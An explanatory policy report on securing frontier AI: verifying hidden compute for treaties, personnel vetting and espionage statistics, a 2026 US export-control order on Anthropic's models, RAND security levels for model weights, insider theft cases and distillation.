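Electricity records could help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and that is probably an undercount. A steady load of this size is therefore a reason to look more closely at a building, but it doesn't prove what is inside.

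The owner can also generate the power privately. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A government with such reactors might be able to power a large site without using the public grid.

A data centre is hardest to hide while it is being built. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for them through suppliers' records, as well as news reports and social media posts about construction. According to the paper, these methods will probably work poorly for data centres that are under water or otherwise well hidden, if their operators are careful.

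*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a government could train models under water with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only if it met demanding conditions. Few firms can make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions, so other governments would have a good chance of noticing the construction. The finished site would be much harder to find, although maintenance visits might reveal it. Underground sites, such as those in old mines, would be substantially easier to maintain, and builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

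This resembles the nuclear record in that investigators had a real chance of finding Natanz and Fordow during construction. A government that starts watching only after it has signed an agreement may have missed the most revealing period.

### How many chips could a government hide?

Advanced chips are easier to track than uranium ore because so few companies make them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan under which the United States and China would jointly control these chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and the governments could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the main manufacturer.

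The group also considered a case in which the Chinese government began diverting chips a year before such a deal. It estimated, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The estimate assumes that both governments are competent. It appears in *Additional research for Plan A*, where the group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very unsure.

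One per cent of the total is still a large amount. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret project, before any allowance for detection. That is 150 times the size of a site that satellites can already pick out. To keep every site below that size, the project would need more than 150 separate buildings, each with its own builders, suppliers, guards and technicians. Splitting the project up would make it harder to see from above, but would also make it more likely that someone involved would reveal it.

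### Would anyone notice the missing researchers?

In 1942, Flerov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing papers and inferred that they were working on a bomb. The same inference would be harder today because leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so one more silent team would hardly stand out. It might still attract attention if well-known researchers suddenly left public jobs.

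*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers human sources more promising, including spies, whistleblowers, careless employees and staff whom international inspectors interview. It rates this approach as feasible within a year, but it might be unreliable. By Grimes's formula, a team of 500 has a 1 to 44 per cent chance of exposure over five years, depending on whether it behaves more like the NSA or the FBI laboratory. An intelligence service could raise that chance by actively looking for a source.

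### If training becomes cheaper

*How to Catch a GPU* identifies two trends that could undo much of this. Better methods reduce the computing that a given ability requires, so a limit that covers a dangerous model today will have to fall every year to keep covering it. Better chips also let people fit the same computing into smaller buildings, and methods of training across distant sites let them spread it over more buildings. If the computing needed for some ability halved each year, a task that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 after three years, few enough to run without cooling towers.

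Uranium enrichment went through a similar change. By using centrifuges instead of gaseous diffusion, Iran could put a plant inside a mountain. Intelligence agencies found it anyway, but they needed clues other than the size of the buildings.

More efficient training helps some secret projects more than others. A government that wants to overtake the leading AI companies in secret needs roughly as much computing as they have, and their sites are getting bigger. A government that only wants to reproduce an ability the leaders had a few years earlier can wait until the task fits into an ordinary building. One that steals the finished model weights avoids the training run, which is the part of the work that others are most likely to see.

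## What does personnel vetting catch, and what does it miss?

Stealing a bomb design or a set of model weights is much easier with help from an insider, so governments investigate people before trusting them with secrets. The American vetting system for defence contractors is one of the largest. In June 2026, the White House told officials to offer AI companies help vetting their staff.

### How a contractor's employee gets access

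Before an American firm can get access to classified information, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for a contract that requires such access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines who owns and controls the firm, looking especially for foreign influence. The senior managers need their own clearances, and the firm must appoint a security officer and run a programme to detect insider threats. If DCSA is satisfied, it grants a facility clearance, which makes the firm eligible for classified work.

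The firm can then sponsor employees whose jobs require access. Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, although the government occasionally gives foreigners limited access to particular information. Employees fill in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and crimes. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for the higher clearances, interview the employees and people who know them.

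In the next step, adjudication, an official decides whether the findings are acceptable. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) lists the 13 guidelines for this decision, including allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, crime and earlier security violations. A problem under one guideline doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Someone who ran up debts after an illness and is paying them off may well get a clearance.

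Need-to-know still applies to cleared employees, though Dutch officials overlooked it in Khan's case.

Vetting depends on firms doing what they have promised. In 1985 Randy Jeffries worked as a messenger for the Acme Reporting Company, a cleared firm in Washington that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. He had no clearance, but his job included tearing up classified papers for disposal. He took a pile home and offered it to the Soviet military office. Acme had lied to government inspectors about its procedures, according to Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017).

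DCSA now oversees roughly 12,500 cleared contractor sites. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, counts just over 4,600 security reviews in the 2025 financial year, so most sites were probably not reviewed that year. DCSA also recorded more than 800 security violations.

### How long it takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency was running continuing checks on about four million clearance holders in December 2024, according to Defense One (2025). New applicants wait for months. From April to June 2026, investigations averaged 82 days for the group that includes Top Secret clearances and 57 days for the group that includes Secret ones, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the government's Performance Accountability Council. The goals were 45 and 15 days.

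After the investigation, adjudication takes another 126 days on average for Top Secret clearances and 117 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. Many people start work sooner, because agencies can make a preliminary decision from a few quick checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80 per cent of workers don't have to wait for the final decision, though the estimate covers federal vetting in general and only about half of agencies supplied data.

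All these figures are approximate. GAO has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. The council's two documents for the same quarter give different counts of pending investigations, 121,000 in one and more than 152,000 in the other.

### From periodic reviews to continuous vetting

Investigators used to re-examine people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten. Trouble that began soon after a review could go unnoticed for years. Reviews also missed some spies. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two while selling documents to the Soviet Union and East Germany, even though he lived lavishly and told conflicting stories about where his money came from.

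A predictable review can even do harm. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft manufacturer Northrop, had fallen into debt when his marriage failed. His five-year review was due, and he feared that investigators would discover the debts and he would lose his clearance and job. So in 1984 he tried to raise money by selling secrets to the Soviets, but the people he met were FBI agents.

The government has replaced these reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything worrying. DCSA stopped offering the old reviews at the end of June 2026. Contractors' employees instead update their questionnaire every five years, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment firm's blog.

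Continuous vetting should catch a new arrest or a sudden debt much sooner. But a person has to follow up every alert, and the number of alerts waiting for a fuller investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council rates its own progress on managing risk as "poor" because improvements to the system are late.

### What the convicted spies had in common

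The Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for the Soviet Union for almost two decades. Its researchers have collected public information on Americans who have committed espionage or related offences since 1947. Herbig's 2017 study covers 209 of them.

| Began spying | People | Held a clearance | No clearance | Unknown | Volunteered |
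|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 | 34 of 67 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 | 47 of 74 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 | 39 of 66 |
| Total | 209 | 138 | 62 | 9 | 120 of 207 |

Two-thirds of the offenders held a clearance when they began, so the government had investigated and decided to trust them. Almost a third had no clearance. Some of them had a cleared accomplice, some stole documents, and others relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. The share without clearances has grown partly because prosecutors now bring more cases over unclassified matters, such as illegal exports of military equipment.

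More than half of the spies volunteered, while foreign intelligence services recruited 57 and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. An agency that watches only for foreign recruiters will therefore miss most of the people who decide to spy.

Most of the spies with clearances also seem to have turned to spying after they got them. Herbig and Wiskoff, who studied 150 cases for an earlier report in the series, conclude that people rarely apply for a clearance intending to spy, but decide to later, when opportunity coincides with a need or a grievance. At least 27 per cent had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death in the family, in the months before. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, since many people who never spy have such a crisis in any given year.

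Benjamin Bishop was a retired Army officer in his late fifties, working as a contractor at a military headquarters in Hawaii with one of the highest clearances. In 2011 he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference, began an affair with her and passed secrets to her, including nuclear war plans. The rules required him to report foreign contacts, and he reported her, but changed her name to a man's. No investigation before 2011 could have discovered the affair, and the reporting rule depended on his honesty.

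One exception is Ana Montes, who agreed to work for Cuba while she was a student and then became the top analyst on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency. She spied for about 17 years. Her Cuban training included practice at beating the polygraph.

At least six of the 150 were already spying when they passed vetting to get or keep a clearance. But vetting can limit the damage without identifying the spy. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, volunteered to the Soviets in 1988. Investigators noticed his debts in 1990 and took away his access, although nobody suspected espionage until 1998.

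These studies include only known spies. They can't count the people whom vetting turned away or discouraged from applying, so they show that screening lets some spies through, but not how many more there would be without it.

### Why a good test flags mostly innocent people

About 80 per cent of the 150 spies had at least one problem that the guidelines cover. At least 39 per cent had debts that made them willing to sell secrets, and 27 per cent drank too much. But the government would have difficulty finding spies by looking for such problems, because spies are extremely rare and many other people have debts or drink too much.

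Suppose an employer has 100,000 cleared people, 10 of whom are spies, and uses a test that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everybody else. That is probably better than any real test can do. The test would flag 9 of the 10 spies and about 5,000 of the other 99,990 people, so a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 560 chance of being a spy.

The employer could retest everyone the test flags, since firing them all would be absurd. The table shows what would happen if each new test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of those in earlier tests.

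| After | Spies still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Two tests | 8 | 250 | 3% |
| Three tests | 7 | 12 | 37% |

Real tests tend to be wrong about the same people. An honest person with large debts will look suspicious in every financial check, and someone trained to beat one polygraph will probably beat the next. Repeating them therefore helps less than the table suggests. Different kinds of evidence are more useful, such as a colleague's report that someone keeps copying documents unrelated to their job. Co-workers' suspicions helped catch several spies, including Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who gave documents to Israel.

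Ten spies in 100,000 is also a high estimate. Known espionage peaked in 1985, when 35 Americans were spying or trying to. Defense Department clearances were then held by 4.3 million people, so there was less than one known spy per 100,000 clearance holders. If the true rate were one in 100,000, only one of about every 5,600 people flagged by the first test would be a spy. The true number of spies must be higher than the known number, but nobody knows by how much.

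Continuous vetting has the same problem. By the recruitment blog's figures, it produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year. At that rate, four million people would generate about 180,000 alerts a year, almost none of them about spies. An alert may still justify a conversation, because a person who drives drunk or can't pay the rent may also be careless with secrets or easy to bribe.

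Record checks are also best at finding money trouble, but money has become a less common motive for spying. Herbig found that it was a motive for 45 per cent of spies who began in the 1980s but only 28 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties came second in the later group, at 22 per cent, and credit reports show little evidence of a change of loyalty or conscience.

### Edward Snowden

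In 2013 Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a huge collection of secret documents about PRISM and the agency's other surveillance programmes. He had previously worked for the CIA and held a Top Secret clearance. A private government contractor had reinvestigated him in 2011. Officials later criticised that review as incomplete, but it is unclear what a better one would have found. He had no obvious record of crime or debt to alert investigators, and he said he acted because he had come to think the surveillance violated people's rights.

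Snowden was a systems administrator. Administrators often have to move and copy files they have no reason to read, so his job weakened the need-to-know rule. He collected documents over many months, then took leave and flew to Hong Kong to meet the journalists. American prosecutors have charged him with espionage, but he lives in Russia and has never stood trial. People disagree about whether he was right to expose the programmes, but for the NSA's managers the security failure would have been the same if he had sold the files.

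The agency's response to the leaks relied more on limiting what a trusted person could do alone. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks, describes the changes. Two authorised people must approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. The agency also monitors its staff for unusual behaviour and uses independent audits to find rule violations.

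The two-person rule works even if nobody knows which employee is dishonest. In the earlier example, a spy who needs approval from a randomly chosen colleague has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of getting another spy. The protection is weaker in practice, because a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. Spies can also recruit colleagues. Of the 150 people in the earlier PERSEREC study, 25 worked in groups of three or more. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant, paid serving soldiers for secrets after he retired and lost his own access.

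Such rules also slow everyone down, so they are easiest to justify for rare actions with serious consequences, such as copying a whole archive, and hardest to justify for the hundreds of small tasks an administrator does in a day.

### Bruce Ivins

Unlike Snowden's file, which showed little about his intentions, Bruce Ivins's medical records contained plenty of warnings. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

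For years the FBI treated Ivins as a helpful expert. He examined one of the letters for the investigation, and in 2003 he received the Army's highest civilian award for his vaccine work. Investigators later traced the spores to a flask in his care and found that he had spent unusually long hours alone in his laboratory at night shortly before the letters were mailed. He killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were about to charge him.

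No court tested the evidence against Ivins. A National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The Justice Department's case that he acted alone therefore also depends on circumstantial evidence, and some of his former colleagues don't accept it.

The warning signs are better established. A panel led by a psychiatrist reviewed Ivins's medical records with a federal judge's permission and reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness, obsessions with particular women, and burglaries of student sorority houses. The panel concluded that this history would have disqualified him from a clearance if officials had known about it. Much of it was in records they could have asked for.

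More thorough vetting might therefore have kept Ivins away from anthrax, but that doesn't justify excluding everyone who has had psychiatric treatment. Very few such people are dangerous, so excluding them all would remove many good scientists and discourage the rest from seeking treatment. Laboratories would do much less harm by asking for the psychiatric records of the few people who handle the most dangerous organisms and having a specialist read them.

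The laboratory could also have restricted solitary work by requiring a second scientist in the room. If the FBI is right about what Ivins was doing at night, that rule would have been a serious obstacle. Inventory checks would have been less useful, because anthrax can be regrown from a small sample.

### The order about Anthropic's models

Snowden and Ivins were both American citizens by birth. In 2026 the government's main concern about AI companies was their foreign customers and staff.

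President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, improving data-centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't explain what the vetting would involve.

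One week later the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a far more drastic instruction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its most advanced models, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. American law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export, but the law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

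Reuters obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays its report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also stopped its foreign employees from using them.

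After negotiations, the department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for releases to foreigners inside the country. But the withdrawal covered only those models, so the department could send a similar letter about another model or to another company.

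### Should nationality decide?

The best argument for limits based on nationality is that foreign governments have power over some people that no background check can remove. An employee may have parents in China whom the authorities can threaten, and Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. American investigators also can't freely question an employee's former neighbours in Beijing or trust the police records there. Even when dealing with an ally, they may have to take another government's word, as Groves did with Fuchs.

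The PERSEREC research gives some support to rules based on nationality. Foreign intelligence services recruited about two-fifths of the American spies who had relatives, close friends or business abroad, or similar ties to foreigners in the United States, but only 6 per cent of those without such ties. Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of the 150 spies, but only 3.8 per cent of the American population in 2000. A rule based on nationality is also quick to apply, while a proper investigation takes months.

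On the same numbers, such a rule would miss most spies. If naturalised citizens make up 3.8 per cent of the 100,000 cleared people in the earlier example and 17 per cent of the 10 spies, removing all 3,800 of them would remove one or two spies and leave eight. The employer would lose about 2,200 people for each spy removed. The share of spies who are native-born may since have fallen. Secrecy News, writing about a 2008 update of the research, gives 65 per cent, apparently for the most recent group, which is still a majority.

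The studies cover only American citizens, and the naturalised citizens among them chose to become American. Foreign citizens at an AI company might be more likely to spy or easier for a foreign service to pressure, and no comparable figures exist for them. The calculation therefore can't prove that foreign staff are safe, but it does show that a company that excluded them would still need protection against its American employees.

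AI companies would also lose more than most defence contractors. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of leading AI researchers come from China, judging by where they took their first degree. Some have since become American citizens or permanent residents, but many who lost access would presumably take their skills to a competitor, perhaps in China. The June order also treated British and Canadian employees the same as Chinese ones, which is hard to justify if the worry is Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

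Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a published, risk-based framework for deciding which foreign employees may have sensitive access. It focuses most on people who handle unreleased models, model weights, source code or safety evaluations. Someone who tests whether a model can help with biological weapons may see answers that export law already controls, even if the model itself is unrestricted. A clear framework would also let companies plan, whereas under the June order employees lost access overnight, whatever their record.

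Risk-based vetting has weaknesses too. It costs more, its judgements can be wrong, and officials may treat a Chinese passport as enough evidence of risk. An AI company can't simply copy the clearance system, because clearances are for citizens who need classified information and most AI research isn't classified. The government could still help by warning a company about a known foreign agent or checking names against intelligence files, which no private investigator can do.

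Nationality makes more sense as one consideration alongside family ties, money, conduct and, above all, the person's job. An engineer who can copy a model's weights needs a closer look than one who designs the website, regardless of where either was born. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to the weights of the most advanced models. A company that limits this access to a few dozen people can investigate each of them thoroughly and require a second person's approval before any of them copies anything.

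## Can AI developers keep their models and methods from being taken?

An AI company can't rely only on vetting the people who can copy its model weights, because a rival can get a model's abilities without copying the weights. The rival's engineers can learn the company's methods from people who work there. They can also pay to use the company's model and train their own on its answers, or work everything out for themselves, and background checks can't prevent either.

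### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, which RAND (2024) gives as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief also needs hardware and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. Many employees have to know the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer can't monitor what the thief does with the stolen model or switch it off.

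Model weights are easier to protect because they are large. The weights of leading models filled terabytes in 2024, and a company can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Lowering the limit from a gigabyte to a megabyte per second would increase the time needed to copy out two terabytes from about 33 minutes to 23 days, giving security staff time to notice. The limit can't be very low, because the same machines have to send answers to customers. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and caused almost no disruption, while others expected them to fail and to disrupt normal use.

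According to RAND, at least one and arguably two models that were among the most capable of their time have permanently leaked. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted them online. A year later, a model by the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's computers. No government is publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights, though an agency that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

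### What a thief still needs

Computing hardware is the scarce input for AI, as enrichment plants were for the bomb. But training a model takes far more of it than running one. In 2024 RAND estimated that a leading model's output cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At half a cent, $10,000 would pay for about 1.5 billion words. Export controls on chips can therefore make it hard for a government to train a leading model but do little to stop it from running a stolen one.

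The thief's hardware limits how much work a stolen model can do. A small group could make good use of one copy, but running thousands of copies to speed up a national research programme would take a large data centre.

Unlike stolen plutonium, which can be exploded only once, stolen model weights can be used indefinitely, although they lose much of their value when somebody releases a better model.

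### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) that should stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, attacks sent out at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Individual hackers, capable groups making a modest effort | Not specified |
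| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their ordinary operations | Intelligence services, state-sponsored hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | The few targets such a state cares about most | 8 |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, so a company at SL2 could keep out most professional hackers and still lose its best model to a disgruntled employee. Extra effort in one place also doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, securing one server doesn't protect the weights if someone has left a second copy on an ordinary server.

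The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that was determined to get in. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because most state operations never become public. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about how much protection is enough.

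In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. SL5 would require keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model serves customers, and supervising everyone who goes near them. Serving customers at SL5 would take equipment that nobody had developed, and reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out initial requirements for data centres, which suggests that SL5 was still at the planning stage.

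The strictest level, SL5, need not cover a whole company. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that SL5 doesn't require everybody to work in a sealed facility like those where officials read secret papers. Its most extreme rules would affect only the small groups that work directly with the most advanced models. RAND's experts disagreed about how small these groups have to be. Some insisted on a few dozen people at most, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. Letting researchers use the weights through software that prevents them from copying the file would resolve part of this disagreement.

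### Where the companies stand

Developers seldom describe their security in RAND's terms. In 2024 Google DeepMind rated its security at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, according to Situational Awareness, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop most criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at the company, so it is roughly comparable to SL3.

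In autumn 2026, OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. These groups include nearly every attacker on RAND's scale, but the statement describes OpenAI's aim, not a security level it has reached. One person familiar with the matter said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

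Outsiders broke into both OpenAI and Anthropic that year. In July three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including much of the company's code. In October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. Nobody reported that model weights were taken, and these may have been much better protected than code and messages. Still, small private teams managed these break-ins, and a determined state has far greater resources.

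Competition helps explain why companies don't do more to protect their models and methods. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown may fall behind its American competitors, but if they all accepted it, the country would keep most of its lead. General Groves also put speed first, but he had no commercial rival.

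### Secrets that fit into a conversation

A rival who obtains algorithmic secrets still has to train a model, but can do so more cheaply. These secrets are also harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. Some can be conveyed in a few lines of code or a short conversation, or seen in a glance at somebody's screen. The paper, a follow-up to the RAND study, lists 44 ways to obtain such secrets and sets out five levels of protection against the same five groups of attackers.

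The first two levels mostly extend what well-run companies already do. The third adds formal classification and compartmentalisation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the central principle for protecting methods. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. The researchers acknowledge that these measures would greatly restrict ordinary research. An AI laboratory would also lose the exchange of ideas that Oppenheimer protected at Los Alamos.

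Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about the number of people involved. He wrote in 2024 that thousands of employees could access the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens needed the details of any particular breakthrough. He also points to financial trading firms. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation could destroy such a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This is good evidence that a private company can protect its methods from competitors, but weaker evidence that it can protect them from foreign governments, which have less reason to spy on traders.

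AI companies try to make their staff more careful. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, employees at OpenAI's training sessions hear about a friendly parent at a playground who turns out to be a spy. They learn to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner to spy, and not to wear the company's logo outside the office. These precautions take little effort, but they depend on thousands of people remembering them.

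Employees also change jobs often. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who moved to OpenAI. Even if a court orders former employees to return files, they still know the methods they learned.

### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000.

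The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They were comparable to plans for an enrichment plant, since using them would still require a very large number of chips. While still working at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. One of its documents cited experience with Google's system and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if Ding was in the office.

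A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding, while taking the files, knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Some later news reports still said Ding had stolen the files on China's behalf.

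The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, more than the usual range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case shows that an insider could copy files for months without anyone stopping him. It also suggests that the law is a weak deterrent. Harry Gold was sentenced to 30 years in prison for carrying atomic secrets, and the prospect of less than one year may not discourage an engineer who hopes to run his own company.

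### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, and OpenAI fired him. He is charged with intercepting conversations with a device, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

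The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI in September. They say many of these recordings were about possible trade secrets, and that he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

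Nobody has charged him with espionage or theft. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. A few days later Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is due to start on 20 January, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

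The case is therefore not yet evidence that a foreign government obtained anything from OpenAI. But it points to a weakness in protecting only files, because a microphone in the right room could pick up a secret that no one has written down.

Several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised by the discovery of the device. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The code's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them.

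OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store contains neither the weights nor the critical details of its models. Both accounts may be accurate, since a competitor could learn a good deal from years of ordinary engineering work even if the most important methods were stored elsewhere.

### Learning from a model's answers

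Even if a company keeps its weights and methods perfectly secure, a rival can copy some of its model's abilities through distillation. The rival sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to answer in the same way. The second model learns to imitate those answers without receiving the first one's weights, so it may be much weaker on subjects that the questions didn't cover. The rival also needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough hardware to train it.

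Developers can prohibit distillation in their terms of service, check who their customers are, limit how much each may ask and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. All of these can annoy honest customers, who also ask long series of difficult questions. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to put an AI system online and be sure nobody could extract sensitive information from it. AI developers have no assurance comparable to that of cryptographers, who know from decades of experience that a machine can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it.

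OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used outputs of OpenAI's o1 model to build R1, released in January 2025. In material published with a *Nature* paper later that year, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that its training data came from the web and included some pages containing text written by OpenAI's models. Such text is now so common online that a resemblance between two models is poor evidence of deliberate copying.

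Account records are better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so to detect them Anthropic would have had to notice that the accounts were acting together. The accusation rests on the company's own records, which outsiders can't check. DeepSeek's earlier reply was about OpenAI and doesn't address Anthropic's accusation. The figures also don't measure how much the exchanges improved the accused companies' models.

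### If nobody steals anything

Rivals can also develop the same ability through their own research. This breaks no rules, and the developer loses only its head start. Rivals still need hardware, money and good researchers, but once a company has shown that a model can do something, they know the effort is worthwhile, as the Soviet government knew after Hiroshima.

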